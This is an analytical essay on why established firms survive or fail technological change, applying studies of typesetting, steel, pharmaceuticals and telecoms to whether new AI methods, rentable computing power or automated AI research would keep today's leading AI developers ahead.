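Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu studied more than 50 years of start-ups in speech recognition. Newcomers introduced most of the disruptive technologies, as Christensen would expect, but they typically ended up cooperating with incumbents or being bought by them. In 2010 a start-up called Vlingo developed an app that understood natural speech, although less accurately than existing software understood fixed phrases. Vlingo planned all along to license the technology to phone companies, and it sold the app directly to the public to show them that people wanted it. Newcomers can therefore supply a new technology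 without replacing incumbents.

Whether a technology is disruptive also depends on the firm. The internet suited catalogue retailers, which already sold goods at a distance, but it threatened department stores. This makes the theory hard to use for prediction, because researchers can disagree about whether it applies to a given case.

### How fonts protected the typesetters

To make money from an invention, a firm usually also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff or repair services. The economist David Teece distinguished generic assets, which any firm can buy or rent on the open market, from specialised ones, which particular firms have built up and others cannot easily copy. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which hospitals already trusted for quality and service.

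Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied how such assets affected makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. For about 60 years these machines cast type from hot metal, and Mergenthaler Linotype, Intertype and Monotype dominated the business. Photographic typesetting arrived in 1949, machines using digital cathode-ray tubes about a decade later, and laser typesetting in 1976.

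Tripsas found that the incumbents invested at least as much as newcomers, but that their products were technically inferior in each new period. They therefore seemed badly placed to survive, and a theory based only on skills would predict their rapid replacement. A theory based only on spending would not explain why their machines were inferior.

The incumbents also owned fonts. Newspapers and publishers wanted to keep the look of their pages, and each font belonged to a particular manufacturer. A customer who wanted Helvetica had to buy it from Mergenthaler. Tripsas explains in a 2021 UC Santa Barbara interview, *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, that competitors found these font libraries hard to copy, which gave the typesetter firms time to adapt.

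The firms used that time differently. Intertype was the first of the three incumbents to sell a photographic machine, but it added the new technology to its existing design. After its first attempt failed, Mergenthaler hired specialists to work with an existing team, and designed both a new machine and a new way of making it. This took ten years, and Mergenthaler's fonts kept customers interested while they waited. All three firms owned fonts, so fonts alone cannot explain why Mergenthaler did best. Tripsas attributes the outcomes to a combination of investment, technical skill and specialised assets.

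The fonts protected machine sales only while it was hard to buy the two separately. That changed with Adobe's PostScript, which was, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*, the first software that let people design and distribute fonts independently of the machines that printed them. Adobe licensed fonts from Mergenthaler. As typesetting became fully digital, Mergenthaler stopped making machines and concentrated on selling fonts, the specialised asset that had once protected its machine business.

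### Four industries over 26 years

Rothaermel and Hill looked for the same pattern in four industries that had each gone through one competence-destroying change. They used financial data on established firms from 1972 to 1997.

In computers and steel, newcomers could rely on generic assets. Established computer companies such as DEC and Wang sold expensive machines through their own sales staff, but the new firms assembled personal computers from standard parts and sold them through shops and independent resellers. In steel, small plants called mini-mills melted scrap in electric arc furnaces and could operate efficiently at a tenth of the scale of a traditional plant. They could also sell through existing resellers. Mini-mills grew from nothing to half of American steel sales in 30 years.

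In pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, newcomers needed the incumbents. Biotechnology required very different scientific skills, but a new drug still had to pass clinical trials and reach doctors. The start-up Genentech developed the first biotechnology drug, a genetically engineered insulin, and the established company Eli Lilly managed the trials and sold it. Mobile phone companies relied on the incumbents' switching networks to connect many of their calls.

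Rothaermel and Hill tested four hypotheses about what happens after a competence-destroying change.

1. Incumbents as a group become less profitable if the complementary assets are generic.
2. Incumbents as a group become more profitable if those assets are specialised.
3. Financial strength helps an individual incumbent more when the assets are generic. Newcomers have no need of a partnership, so the incumbent may have to buy one of them outright.
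4. Skill in research and development helps an individual incumbent more when the assets are specialised. Newcomers want partners, and they prefer those that understand the new technology.

For the first two hypotheses, they looked for a lasting change in the trend of each industry's profitability. In simplified form, their equation was

profitability = a + b × time + d × (time since the break) + controls + error.

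The term "time since the break" is zero until the date when the trend changes, so d measures how much the slope changed. Rothaermel and Hill estimated that date from the data. They controlled for market concentration, economic growth and the season. They ran the test separately on return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) and return on assets. The table gives their estimates of d, with the year of the break.

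| Industry | Complementary assets | Return on equity | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Generic | −0.89 (1983) | −0.38 (1983) |
| Steel | Generic | −1.54 (1981) | −0.23 (1981) |
| Pharmaceuticals | Specialised | +0.38 (1986) | +0.11 (1985) |
| Telecommunications | Specialised | +0.26 (1985) | +0.34 (1988) |

All eight estimates have the predicted sign. Seven are statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception is return on assets in telecommunications, for which only annual data existed. The signs are more reliable than the sizes. For example, if the steel figure meant percentage points per quarter, it would imply a fall of nearly 100 points by 1997.

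The results for individual firms were more mixed. They supported the fourth hypothesis on both measures, so research skill seemed to matter more where incumbents had specialised assets. The third hypothesis held for return on equity, but for return on assets the difference between the two settings was the reverse of what it predicted, so the value of a large cash reserve is uncertain.

Rothaermel and Hill compare only two industries with two others, each with one change of technology, and other events could have produced the same result. The American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, a year before the break in telecommunications profits. Drug companies may have earned more from conventional medicines. Rothaermel and Hill acknowledge both possibilities, but they reject foreign imports as the explanation for steel's continued decline, because imports peaked in the early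 1980s and then fell.

The firms' dealings with each other support the explanation. After the change, pharmaceutical companies entered an average of 78 alliances a year and telecommunications companies 53, compared with five for computer companies and six for steel companies. At the end of the period, incumbents sold seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, although they had developed none of them. Those seven earned more than $5 billion a year, and the incumbents kept about half.

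### When old assets mislead

A valuable asset can also lead a firm to choose the wrong version of a new technology. Wu and colleagues describe a choice between one approach that uses the firm's existing assets and another that customers are more likely to want. A newcomer without such assets can take the second. An incumbent may rationally choose the first, even if it knows that the technology is less promising, because its factories or sales staff partly compensate for the technology's weakness.

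The cash-register company NCR bought an early computer maker in 1953. That firm's computers used binary arithmetic, which suited scientists but alarmed NCR's sales staff, so NCR had its engineers design a decimal machine. Polaroid wanted to combine a digital camera with an instant printer because that would use its film factories. Kodak's Photo CD system stored pictures on a disc, but customers still had to take them on film.

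Tripsas puts more weight on what managers believed. Polaroid made its money by selling cameras cheaply and film at a high margin, and its managers thought this was the only way to profit. They could have released digital cameras early, but held them back until the cameras could produce an instant print. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a manager who misjudges the market may make the same decision as one who is protecting a factory.

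Fujifilm faced the same decline in film and did much better. It began research on digital technology in 1975, and by 1978 it described itself as an "audio-visual information recording company". Gans, drawing on Tripsas, argues that this broader identity made it easier for managers to accept new ways of earning money. Fujifilm also had businesses in medical X-rays, magnetic tape and graphic arts, so it depended less on photographers than its description suggests.

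Researchers disagree about how an incumbent should organise its response to a new technology. Macher and Richman (2004), in *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, studied Motorola, IBM and Kodak, which set up internal ventures, formed partnerships or bought other companies to develop new products away from old routines. Gans objects that firms often cannot integrate what a separate unit has learned into the main business. Fujifilm kept its digital work inside its main research division, whereas Polaroid separated the two. The best choice may depend on the kind of change. Separation protects a small new market from the demands of existing customers, but an architectural change requires the people who make the main product to learn a new way of putting it together.

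### How often do incumbents and pioneers succeed?

Case studies cannot show how common these failures are. In 2000 Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis published *The Incumbent's Curse?*, a study of 64 radical innovations in consumer durables and office products over about 150 years. They counted an innovation as radical if it used a substantially different technology and gave customers much more benefit for their money. Outsiders introduced slightly more of these innovations than incumbents over the whole period, but incumbents introduced most of those that came after the Second World War.

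The growth of corporate research laboratories is one likely reason for the change. The finding undermines the belief that established firms rarely produce radical innovations, but it is weaker evidence about whether those firms survive. Kodak's digital camera would count as a radical innovation by an incumbent, even though Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

Pioneers, the first firms to sell a new type of product, have a worse record than many business histories imply. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis examined 50 product categories. They used reports written at the time because earlier studies had relied on surviving firms and so missed many failed pioneers. Nearly half of the pioneers failed, and their average market share was only about 10%. Firms that led during the market's early growth did much better, though they entered 13 years after the pioneer on average.

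### What counts as survival?

The studies measure different things. Tushman and Anderson looked at firms entering and leaving an industry, Henderson and Clark at sales of each new product, and Rothaermel and Hill at the average profits of established firms. One company can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another. Rothaermel and Hill list IBM among the computer incumbents that lost ground to newcomers such as Compaq, Intel and Microsoft, but Macher and Richman chose IBM's personal computer as an example of a successful response.

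When a study was written also matters. In 2004, Macher and Richman described Kodak's digital work as a struggle that had produced gains, but Kodak sought bankruptcy protection eight years later. They had deliberately chosen three companies that responded well, and they warn that three cases cannot support broad conclusions. Collections of famous failures have the opposite bias. John Sutton's study of how long market leaders last avoids some of this bias by starting with leaders rather than upheavals.

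Even the best evidence covers few changes per industry: four among aligner makers, three among typesetters and one in each of Rothaermel and Hill's industries. Researchers also classified most of the changes after they knew which firms had won. This risks circular reasoning, since researchers may judge incumbents' assets to be specialised because the incumbents survived.

Rothaermel and Hill argue that people can classify a technology once it exists, before its effects on an industry are clear. In their view, an observer in 1973 could have predicted that genetic engineering would change how companies discovered drugs without changing how they sold them. But many biotechnology start-ups failed to see this and spent years trying to become complete drug companies.

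### A checklist for survival

Cozzolino and Rothaermel, in *Discontinuities, competition, and cooperation*, reduce the problem to whether the new technology still needs the incumbents' core knowledge and whether selling it still needs their complementary assets. The table shows the outcome they predict for each combination.

| | Incumbents' other assets still needed | Other assets no longer needed |
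|---|---|---|
| **Core knowledge still needed** | Competition continues much as before | Incumbents join forces with each other |
| **Core knowledge no longer needed** | Incumbents form alliances with newcomers or buy them | Newcomers replace incumbents |

They expect alliances where patents or other means protect a newcomer's knowledge, and acquisitions where that protection is weak. These are theoretical predictions, but the lower row matches what happened in pharmaceuticals and steel. Together with the industry studies, they suggest that an incumbent is more likely to last under the following conditions.

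- The new technology builds on skills that the incumbent's staff already have.
- Newcomers need an asset that the incumbent controls and cannot quickly buy, rent or build a substitute.
- Customers cannot easily obtain that asset separately from the incumbent's main product.
- The incumbent expects the change to happen with or without it, and so has no reason to delay.
- Its engineers understand how the whole product works and can recognise a better design from a competitor.
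- It has enough time and money to recover from a failed first attempt.
- Its managers are willing to give up an old source of profit when the new technology no longer supports it.

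## Would a new way of building AI unseat today's leaders?

The technology behind AI has changed several times since 2012, which provides a first test of the checklist. Established developers mostly had the skills each change required. Google still lost its lead to a company that scaled up Google's own invention, and took more than two years to regain it. The next change would probably leave today's leaders in front if it needed a great deal of computing power, but could unseat them if it needed very little.

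### Five changes of technology

No index covers the whole period, so the table's answers for the years before GPT-4 are judgements. The last column applies Tushman and Anderson's distinction to whoever was ahead before each change.

| Change | Ahead before | Ahead after | Old leaders' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2012) | Vision researchers using hand-designed features | University of Toronto, then Google | Mostly destroyed |
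| Transformers and large language models (2017–2020) | Google | OpenAI | Enhanced |
| Chatbots (2022) | OpenAI, with Google close | OpenAI | Enhanced |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Enhanced |
| Coding agents (2025) | Microsoft's GitHub, using OpenAI models | Anthropic | Enhanced |

Before 2012, the best image-recognition programs looked for features that researchers had designed by hand, such as patterns of edges. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network with many layers to find its own features. Their program, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Years of work on hand-designed features lost most of their value. The three of them had trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards, and Google bought their company in 2013.

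Developers built reasoning models by keeping their existing base models and changing the training that came afterwards. They trained the models on problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers. OpenAI's first reasoning models took the top place from Anthropic in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, and Google took the top place with its own reasoning model in March 2025.

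GitHub Copilot was the best-known AI coding product when such products mainly suggested the next few lines of code. A coding agent takes on a whole task, editing files, running the program and correcting its own mistakes. Anthropic needed no new kind of expertise to build its coding agent, Claude Code, which it released in 2025. Claude Code put the company ahead in this market, although OpenAI held first place on Epoch AI's index for most of that year.

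So only the first of the five changes clearly made the leaders' skills obsolete, though this depends on whose skills one counts. A specialist in earlier language models might well say the transformer did the same. But for a large company with many kinds of AI researcher, the transformer made existing data centres and engineering experience more valuable.

### How Google lost the lead with its own invention

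Earlier language models mostly read a text one word at a time. The transformer, which eight Google researchers developed in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. This lets chips do much of the work in parallel and makes far larger models practical. According to Advisor Perspectives (2023), the researchers experimented for five months and wrote up their results without realising how important they were. Technology companies often shared new techniques then to get feedback and attract talent.

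Google had the transformer's inventors, huge data centres and its own AI chips, called TPUs. In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a recorded public talk, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google had failed to take the transformer seriously enough, had spent too little on scaling it up and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI meanwhile built ever larger transformers, reaching GPT-3 in 2020. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had further trained using people's ratings of its answers.

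Brin was recalling events from years earlier and had reasons to present them favorably, but his account fits Christensen's theory better than Tushman and Anderson's. A chatbot that invented facts was a poor product by the standards of Google's search users, but OpenAI had no search engine to protect. Google used transformers to improve its search results, but its managers held back the chatbot, much as Polaroid's managers held back digital cameras.

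OpenAI was also less of an outsider than it looked. Brin points out that some of its people came from Google, including Sutskever. He had joined Google when it bought the AlexNet team's company, and he left to co-found OpenAI in 2015. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied it with data centres. OpenAI therefore overtook Google using skills that came partly from Google and computing power that came from Microsoft. Biotechnology start-ups relied similarly on established drug companies but did not usually overtake them.

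Google returned to first place 28 months after ChatGPT appeared. Brin credits the company's long investment in neural networks, chips and data centres. Like Mergenthaler after its first photographic typesetter failed, Google had valuable assets that gave it time for a second attempt.

### Could today's leaders copy a new method in time?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing power, argues that incumbents would take over almost any new method before its inventors could exploit it. A method that beats current techniques with a little computing power should do even better with a lot of it. The inventors would then need a giant data centre, and Nesov estimates that turning even a country's budget into usable computing power takes one to two years. By that time the large developers would have rebuilt the method on a grander scale. An inventor can stay ahead only if

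time to obtain enough computing power < time for rivals to learn, copy and scale up the method.

Suppose a newcomer invents a better way of building AI but has 5% of the leader's computing power. By a rough calculation, its method must be more than 20 times as efficient as the leader's for the newcomer to pull ahead. Once the leader adopts the same method, the newcomer loses that advantage and is left with 5% of the leader's computing power.

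Nesov estimates that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus of the kind due for completion in 2026 costs about $45 billion. A single developer might need five gigawatts within a few years, which would cost about $200 billion. He concludes that these costs already shut out almost every potential newcomer.

His main example is the spread of reasoning models, and the dates support him. Competitors matched OpenAI in four to six months, well under the one to two years he allows for building a data centre. DeepSeek was one of the quickest despite having far less computing power than the American leaders, so being large did not make a developer faster at copying. But DeepSeek's later models fell as much as nine months behind, as one would expect if computing power determines who gains most from a shared method.

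Google's experience with chatbots fits less well. Google had the skills, the chips and its own language model, but still took 28 months to regain first place, longer than Nesov's estimate for building a data centre. Copying takes longer when managers do not want the product. Managers are less likely to hesitate now, because every leading developer has seen what happened to Google and expects its rivals to act. Gilbert and Newbery's argument implies that an incumbent has the most reason to spend when it believes someone else will develop the invention anyway.

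Secrecy could lengthen the copying time too. Google published the transformer, whereas leading developers now keep many of their methods secret. But researchers still take knowledge with them when they change companies. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was leaving Google for OpenAI, after Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back him and part of his start-up's team. Two days later John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, announced a move from Google to Anthropic. Researchers like these know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run very large experiments, and little of that knowledge is in published papers or code.

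Scott Alexander reaches a conclusion similar to Nesov's with a different argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post. He argues that human-level AI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm, meaning a new basic way of building AI. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power, so any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly try it at full size.

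Alexander also estimates how soon such a change might come, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. The rule assumes that we are observing a technology at a random point in its life. If it is a years old, the chance that something replaces it within the next r years is

P = r / (a + r).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a change as deep as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. These figures are only a starting point, since the rule uses only the technology's age, but they are high enough to make who would benefit a practical question.

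Alexander expects the leading companies to leave new paradigms alone while language models keep improving with scale. If progress stalled, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had. This is plausible, but it would give newcomers time to work on alternatives the leaders had neglected. A leader also has to be "willing to bet on" an alternative, which Google was not in 2017.

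### What if the new method needed little computing power?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, rejects the assumption that the next method will need giant data centres. In a 2025 essay he argued that language models will never reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task), but that a different kind of learning program will.

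Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Much of the cortex, its outer layer, repeats roughly the same structure, and the genome that specifies it is small. He infers that the brain's way of learning must be fairly simple, even though nobody yet understands it. The same design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that a program using this design could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022, perhaps on a single gaming graphics card.

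If Byrnes is right, the time needed to obtain computing power falls almost to zero and Nesov's argument fails. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide to be able to train such a system once they know how. He also thinks that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two calendar years. The incumbents could copy the method as easily as anyone else, but possibly too late to matter.

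AlexNet shows that a small team with ordinary hardware can make established skills obsolete. It supports the rest of the argument less well, because its inventors soon joined Google and later models needed vastly more computing power. Researchers have since designed several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, that roughly match it without clearly beating it. That suggests scale has mattered more than design. But these alternatives are all still forms of deep learning, so they provide little evidence about a method modelled on the brain.

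Byrnes also argues that so valuable an idea could have gone unfound because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He further argues that language models will be no more than handy research tools in the search for the next method. If they turn out to do much of the searching themselves, the companies that run the most of them have a better chance of finding it.

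No one can currently rule out his scenario. The brain proves that efficient general learning is possible, but not that a small team is close to reproducing it. A newcomer therefore seems less likely to take the lead through such a discovery alone than with the help of a powerful ally, but incumbents would be far less prepared for the discovery.

### What if scaling stopped paying off?

Newcomers could also reach the frontier without a breakthrough. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) considered what would happen if adding computing power and text to pretraining brought smaller and smaller gains. Leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and they faced a shortage of text. The world's stock was perhaps 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion.

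If pretraining stopped producing better models, the leaders would stall and others would catch up. Demand for the scarcest chips would fall, making them cheaper for everyone else. Researchers might leave to found competitors, and investors might spread their money over many small developers because nobody could predict where the next advance would come from.

Caputo also described how scale might become important again. Developers could use more computing power when a model answers, use existing models to produce new training data, or automate research so that extra computing power reliably produced new ideas. Events have followed this second path more closely. The top score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising, no new company has reached first place since March 2025, and the crowding that Raman and colleagues measured has occurred below the top.

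Brin thinks better algorithms have contributed more to AI progress over the past decade than additional computing power, and that people notice scaling because data centres are so visible. This need not contradict Nesov. If improvements in algorithms spread quickly and computing power does not, most progress can come from algorithms even though leadership depends on computing power.

The start-ups founded by famous researchers have so far had trouble with this. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, written in late 2025, listed Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which had raised more than $1 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Yann LeCun was leaving Meta to work on models that reason about the physical world. Training one frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios suggested that larger companies might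 end up buying such start-ups. This has partly begun, with Nvidia hiring the team behind Essential AI in June 2026, including Ashish Vaswani, another of the transformer's inventors.

### Is computing power generic or specialised?

In Teece's terms, computing power protects incumbents only if newcomers cannot buy or rent it on the open market. Newcomers can get enough for a moderately large project. Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, agreed in June 2026 to rent capacity from SpaceX for $150 million a month until the end of 2029. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months. According to OODA Loop, Reflection got immediate access to Nvidia's GB300, one of the best AI chips available, so it did not have to wait one to two years for a building.

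Renting became easier still in November. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese-language report of figures from SemiAnalysis, described a cut in SpaceX's prices for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They fell from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. At that price the whole cluster would cost

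50,000 × $5 × 8,760 hours ≈ $2.2 billion a year.

A well-funded start-up could pay for several months of that. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus across the market, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers thought some start-ups had rented too much. Prices have fallen for only a few weeks and the decline may not last, but it shows how quickly scarcity can ease.

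Computing on the scale of the leading companies is harder to get. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, so Reflection's lease costs about 8% of Anthropic's monthly bill. Much of the future supply is also already under contract. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. Some of its computing contracts last as long as 20 years. A contract does not guarantee a working data centre, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes booked capacity from capacity that has power and permits.

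Chips are not perfectly interchangeable either. SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1, its first large data centre, to its other sites because of delays between them and mismatched chips. It leased the centre to Anthropic after failing to make it work for Grok, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic could use the centre, having spent years building software that assigns work to four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A newcomer would not have that software at first.

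PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency departure from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reorganised work and delays. Under the original agreement, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's own filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Switching would therefore be expensive but not prohibitive, costing the equivalent of two and a half to four months' rent. The agreement also let either side cancel on 90 days' notice, which is a risk for any developer that rents from a competitor.

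Google, with its own chips and data centres, comes closest to having a specialised asset, but other companies can also get some of its chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a proposed debt deal of about $36 billion to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, though nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed. Google could refuse to supply a newcomer, but the newcomer could still turn to Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX.

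Computing power is therefore generic for a project of Reflection's size. At the scale of the largest training runs it is scarce and slow to obtain, but it can still be bought. Companies that own it will rent it to competitors for a high enough price, as SpaceX does. So it protects its owners more reliably than it protects the developers with the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, though long contracts give them some of an owner's security. But the typesetters' fonts stopped protecting machine sales once customers could get the fonts separately, and computing power has always been available separately from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

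Long contracts could become a burden if a new method needs far less computing power or a different kind of chip, because Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its capacity. Wu and colleagues found that incumbents tend to choose the version of a new technology that uses what they already own. A developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres has a similar reason to prefer methods that need them and to overlook one that doesn't.

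### What the theory predicts

The likely result depends on how much of the leaders' knowledge and computing power the new method still requires.

If a new method builds on what today's leaders already know, as reasoning models did, the leading group should stay much the same. First place may change hands, but the others should catch up within about six months. If a newcomer took first place with such a method and kept it for well over a year, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

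Cozzolino and Rothaermel's scheme leads to a different answer if a new method makes the leaders' skills obsolete but still needs enormous computing power. The inventors should then ally with a company that owns data centres, or sell themselves to one. Google is well placed, and so are Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, even though their own models trail. Anthropic and OpenAI are more vulnerable, because the inventors could go directly to the companies that these two rent computing power from. OpenAI rose in this way, with Microsoft's help.

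A method that needed neither would remove both protections, and newcomers should then replace incumbents, as makers of electronic calculators did. The warning sign would be a small developer matching the best models on private tests with perhaps 1% of the computing power they used for training, through a method the leaders could not reproduce within a year. DeepSeek's early reasoning model came near the top at low cost, but it used much the same method as everyone else, and its maker soon fell behind.

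Nesov makes the boldest claim, which is therefore the easiest to refute. It would be wrong if a newcomer took the lead with a method that needs giant data centres, rented those data centres on ordinary terms, and was still ahead two years after its rivals learned how the method worked.

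## Will AI that does AI research lock in the leader?

Competitors have usually matched a new method within about six months. AI that does AI research could change this, because the developer with the best model would also have the best help in building the next one. A small lead might then grow until nobody could close it. Research has sped up inside the leading companies, and by the most thorough estimate progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still level at the end of November 2026. Even in theory, faster research favours the leader less than it seems to, because the gap in capability can become enormous while the follower stays the same number of months behind.

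### A lead that compounds

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop. AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems that add still more research capacity. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement, and they use "intelligence explosion" for the very rapid growth it might cause.

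Some factors slow the loop. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work, and a long training run takes months no matter how many researchers a developer has. Experts disagree about whether these factors will outweigh the speedup from automating research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) documents such disagreements in interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities.

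A simple model shows what the loop would do to a lead. Let A be a company's level of technology, which grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^φ.

Here k is the company's research resources, and φ is how strongly its existing technology affects further progress. Better AI researchers raise φ, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it.

Suppose two companies have the same k and φ, but one starts six months before the other. Each company's technology level, A, grows at a proportional rate of kA^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances, so the leader grows proportionally more slowly than the follower and the ratio between their levels shrinks. If φ is exactly 1, the ratio stays constant. If φ is above 1, the leader grows proportionally faster and the ratio increases.

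The follower stays six months behind the leader in all three cases. The equation contains no dates and is the same for both companies, so the follower passes through the same levels as the leader and takes just as long to get from one to the next. The table shows the leader's level divided by the follower's, for an invented case in which both start at a level of 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| φ | 6 months after the leader's start | 18 months | 23 months |
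|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 7.00 |

When φ is 2, the leader is seven times as advanced as the follower after 23 months. If the leader stopped there, the follower would still catch up six months later.

When technology grows at a steady exponential rate, the value of a lead is easy to calculate:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable if it doubles every three months. Faster progress therefore makes the same lead more valuable wherever relative capability matters, such as in winning customers or breaking into a competitor's computers.

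If φ is above 1, the equation also gives an infinite level of technology at a finite date, which is 24 months in the example with φ at 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If a new generation of models always takes at least a few months, growth could still be faster than exponential, but a six-month lead would amount to only a generation or two.

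### When the leader has more chips

Real companies have different resources. If the leader's k is r times the follower's, the lag changes over time:

lag = initial lag + (r − 1) × time since the leader started.

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so how much extra computing power raises k depends on how much research relies on experiments. A rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labour and computing power for experiments as about equally important. On that assumption, a company with twice as much computing power for experiments as an equally skilled competitor would find improvements about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. Its lead would grow by roughly five months for every year of its own progress. A follower with more chips than the leader would gain ground in the same way, so Google's large supply matters even when its models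 are behind.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users of coding agents at OpenAI run up computing costs of as much as $23,000 a day. A company with more chips could therefore run many more automated researchers than a rival with an identical model.

A large AI workforce might make up for a shortage of chips for experiments, or it might leave more researchers waiting for them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. In one, labour could readily replace computing power. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, research needed both to grow together. If the second is right,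 a company with few chips could not keep up by using capable AI researchers, but a lack of computing power would soon limit even the leader's acceleration.

### How followers learn from the leader

The simple model also assumes that a follower discovers everything for itself. Suppose instead that it copies a fraction s of the difference each year:

dA_F/dt = k_F × A_F^φ + s(A_L − A_F),

where L marks the leader and F the follower. Take φ as 1, and give the leader a k of 1 and the follower a k of 0.8. Without copying, the lag grows by three months a year. If the follower copies at a rate of 0.5, the lag settles at about four months, even though the leader keeps its advantage in resources.

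Companies once did much of this copying by reading published research. A company that reads about a working method does not have to search for it, so its lag shrinks by the time the search would have taken. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a spring 2026 essay from Second Thoughts, points out that the leading American developers now rarely publish their advances, while Chinese developers describe many of theirs. Published knowledge therefore flows mostly towards the leaders and may lengthen their lead.

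Researchers who change employers know which experiments failed as well as which succeeded, so their new colleagues can avoid months of wasted work. Whether this shortens the lag depends on where they go. A move from OpenAI to a small start-up would help a follower, but John Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic helped a company that was already ahead.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and hides the full reasoning of its own reasoning models partly to make such copying harder. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese developers also save effort by concentrating on areas where American models have already succeeded. If so, progress in China might slow down if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Learning from the leader in these ways can help a follower get close, but does little to help it move ahead.

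Stealing the leader's model weights could close most of the gap in a day. If the theft happened two months after the leader finished training the model, the thief would be two months behind, plus the time needed to put the model to work. The thief would still need enough chips to run it as a research workforce, so theft would help a large company or a government more than a small group.

### Could a competitor use the leader's own AI?

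Parker Whitfill, who wrote the study of computing power with Cheryl Wu, doubts that AI self-improvement will keep today's leaders ahead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 and take the lead at a fraction of the cost, without having paid to develop the earlier models. To prevent this, OpenAI would need a legal or technical way to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and Whitfill asks why anyone expects it to have one.

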